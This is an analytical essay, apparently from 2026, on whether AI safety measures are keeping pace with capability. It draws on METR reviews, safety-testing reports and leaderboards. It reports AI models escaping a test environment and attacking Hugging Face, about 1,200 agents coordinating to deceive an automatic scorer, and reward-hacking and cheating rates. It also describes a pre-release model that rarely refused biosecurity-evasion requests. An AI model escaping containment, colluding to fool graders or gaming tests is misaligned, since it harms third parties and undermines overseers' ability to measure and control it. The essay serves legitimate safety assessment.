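In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

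This is a judgement about whether safety is sufficient at a given time. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its safety policy likewise assesses catastrophic risk based on its models' capabilities and the measures in place to limit harm. A model may be low risk because it behaves well, because safeguards would stop it or because it can't cause a catastrophe. If it can't cause one, the risk can stay low even while its behaviour gets worse. A finding of low risk in July therefore doesn't show whether safety has grown faster than capability, more slowly or not at all.

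If risk is low because models have limited capability, it is less likely to stay low as they become more capable. Suppose a model would need to gain 12 index points before it could carry out serious sabotage undetected. At 12 points a year, developers would have a year to improve its behaviour and their safeguards, but at twice that rate they would have only six months. This reasoning connects METR's two findings, although neither compares growth rates.

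METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed judgement about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives, so crossing it is a concern only if the developer fails to notice or doesn't respond in time.

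### The case that safety is lagging

The best evidence that safety is lagging is what capable models have done when safeguards failed. In July 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model a hacking challenge. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, partly about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Models were already known to cheat, but weaker ones could not have carried out this attack.

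The incident shows that a leading developer's safety measures were insufficient for the capability of its own models, at least during testing, though one incident doesn't establish a trend. METR's October review also suggests this, because it attributes low risk mostly to a factor that is disappearing.

Safeguards can also get worse between releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with the separate biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although previous models had refused in the same situation. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Every version refused throughout when full safeguards were on, so testing only with the filters on would have missed the regression.

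*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends greatly on the least secure capable model available. On the tracker's reward-hacking test, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Averaging these rates with those of the safest models, or plotting only the best model of each generation, would hide most of the risk.

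Tests of dangerous capabilities also lag behind the models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the publicly described biology benchmarks have all saturated rapidly, and that outsiders know little about the quality of most other biorisk tests. For hacking, Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, cites a security firm's co-founder, who says the firm's agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks. This is evidence that measurement is behind capability, not that models are behaving worse, but it makes it harder for developers to know how strong their safeguards have to be.

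The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five large developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Without a threshold, a company can't use its framework to determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The case that safety is keeping pace

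Several measured failure rates have fallen sharply while models became more capable, which is the best evidence for the opposite view. Newer Claude models leave the weakened sandbox less often and cheat less, and overstepping in OpenAI's misconduct test fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheat in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, although that comparison mixes models of different sizes.

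These results come from different tests, and Gray Swan's is independent of the developers. All of them contradict the claim that leading developers' models behave worse as they become more capable.

Safeguards against misuse have improved too. The UK AI Security Institute found that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Hours of expert work are a more meaningful unit than percentage points because they measure the effort an attacker needs. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher who looks for new attacks also says that some models' safeguards are improving considerably. But the institute's experts still broke every system they tested, and the improvement is uneven between developers.

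In biology, safeguards may have improved more than capability in the latest update. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. With its production safeguards on, the model refused every request in the screening test. An attacker would therefore have gained little from this update, even if the model's general capability improved.

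The optimistic case is strongest for known kinds of misconduct at a few leading developers. It is weaker for rare or unfamiliar failures, because developers can train against behaviour they already know how to test. Misconduct by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models fell in the months around the Hugging Face attack, when both developers had an obvious reason to work on this behaviour. Reductions from such targeted work would be real progress, but they would give little assurance about failures that nobody has thought to test. And because GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate is only 0.8% on Gray Swan's current test, the test can barely show whether the model's successor is safer.
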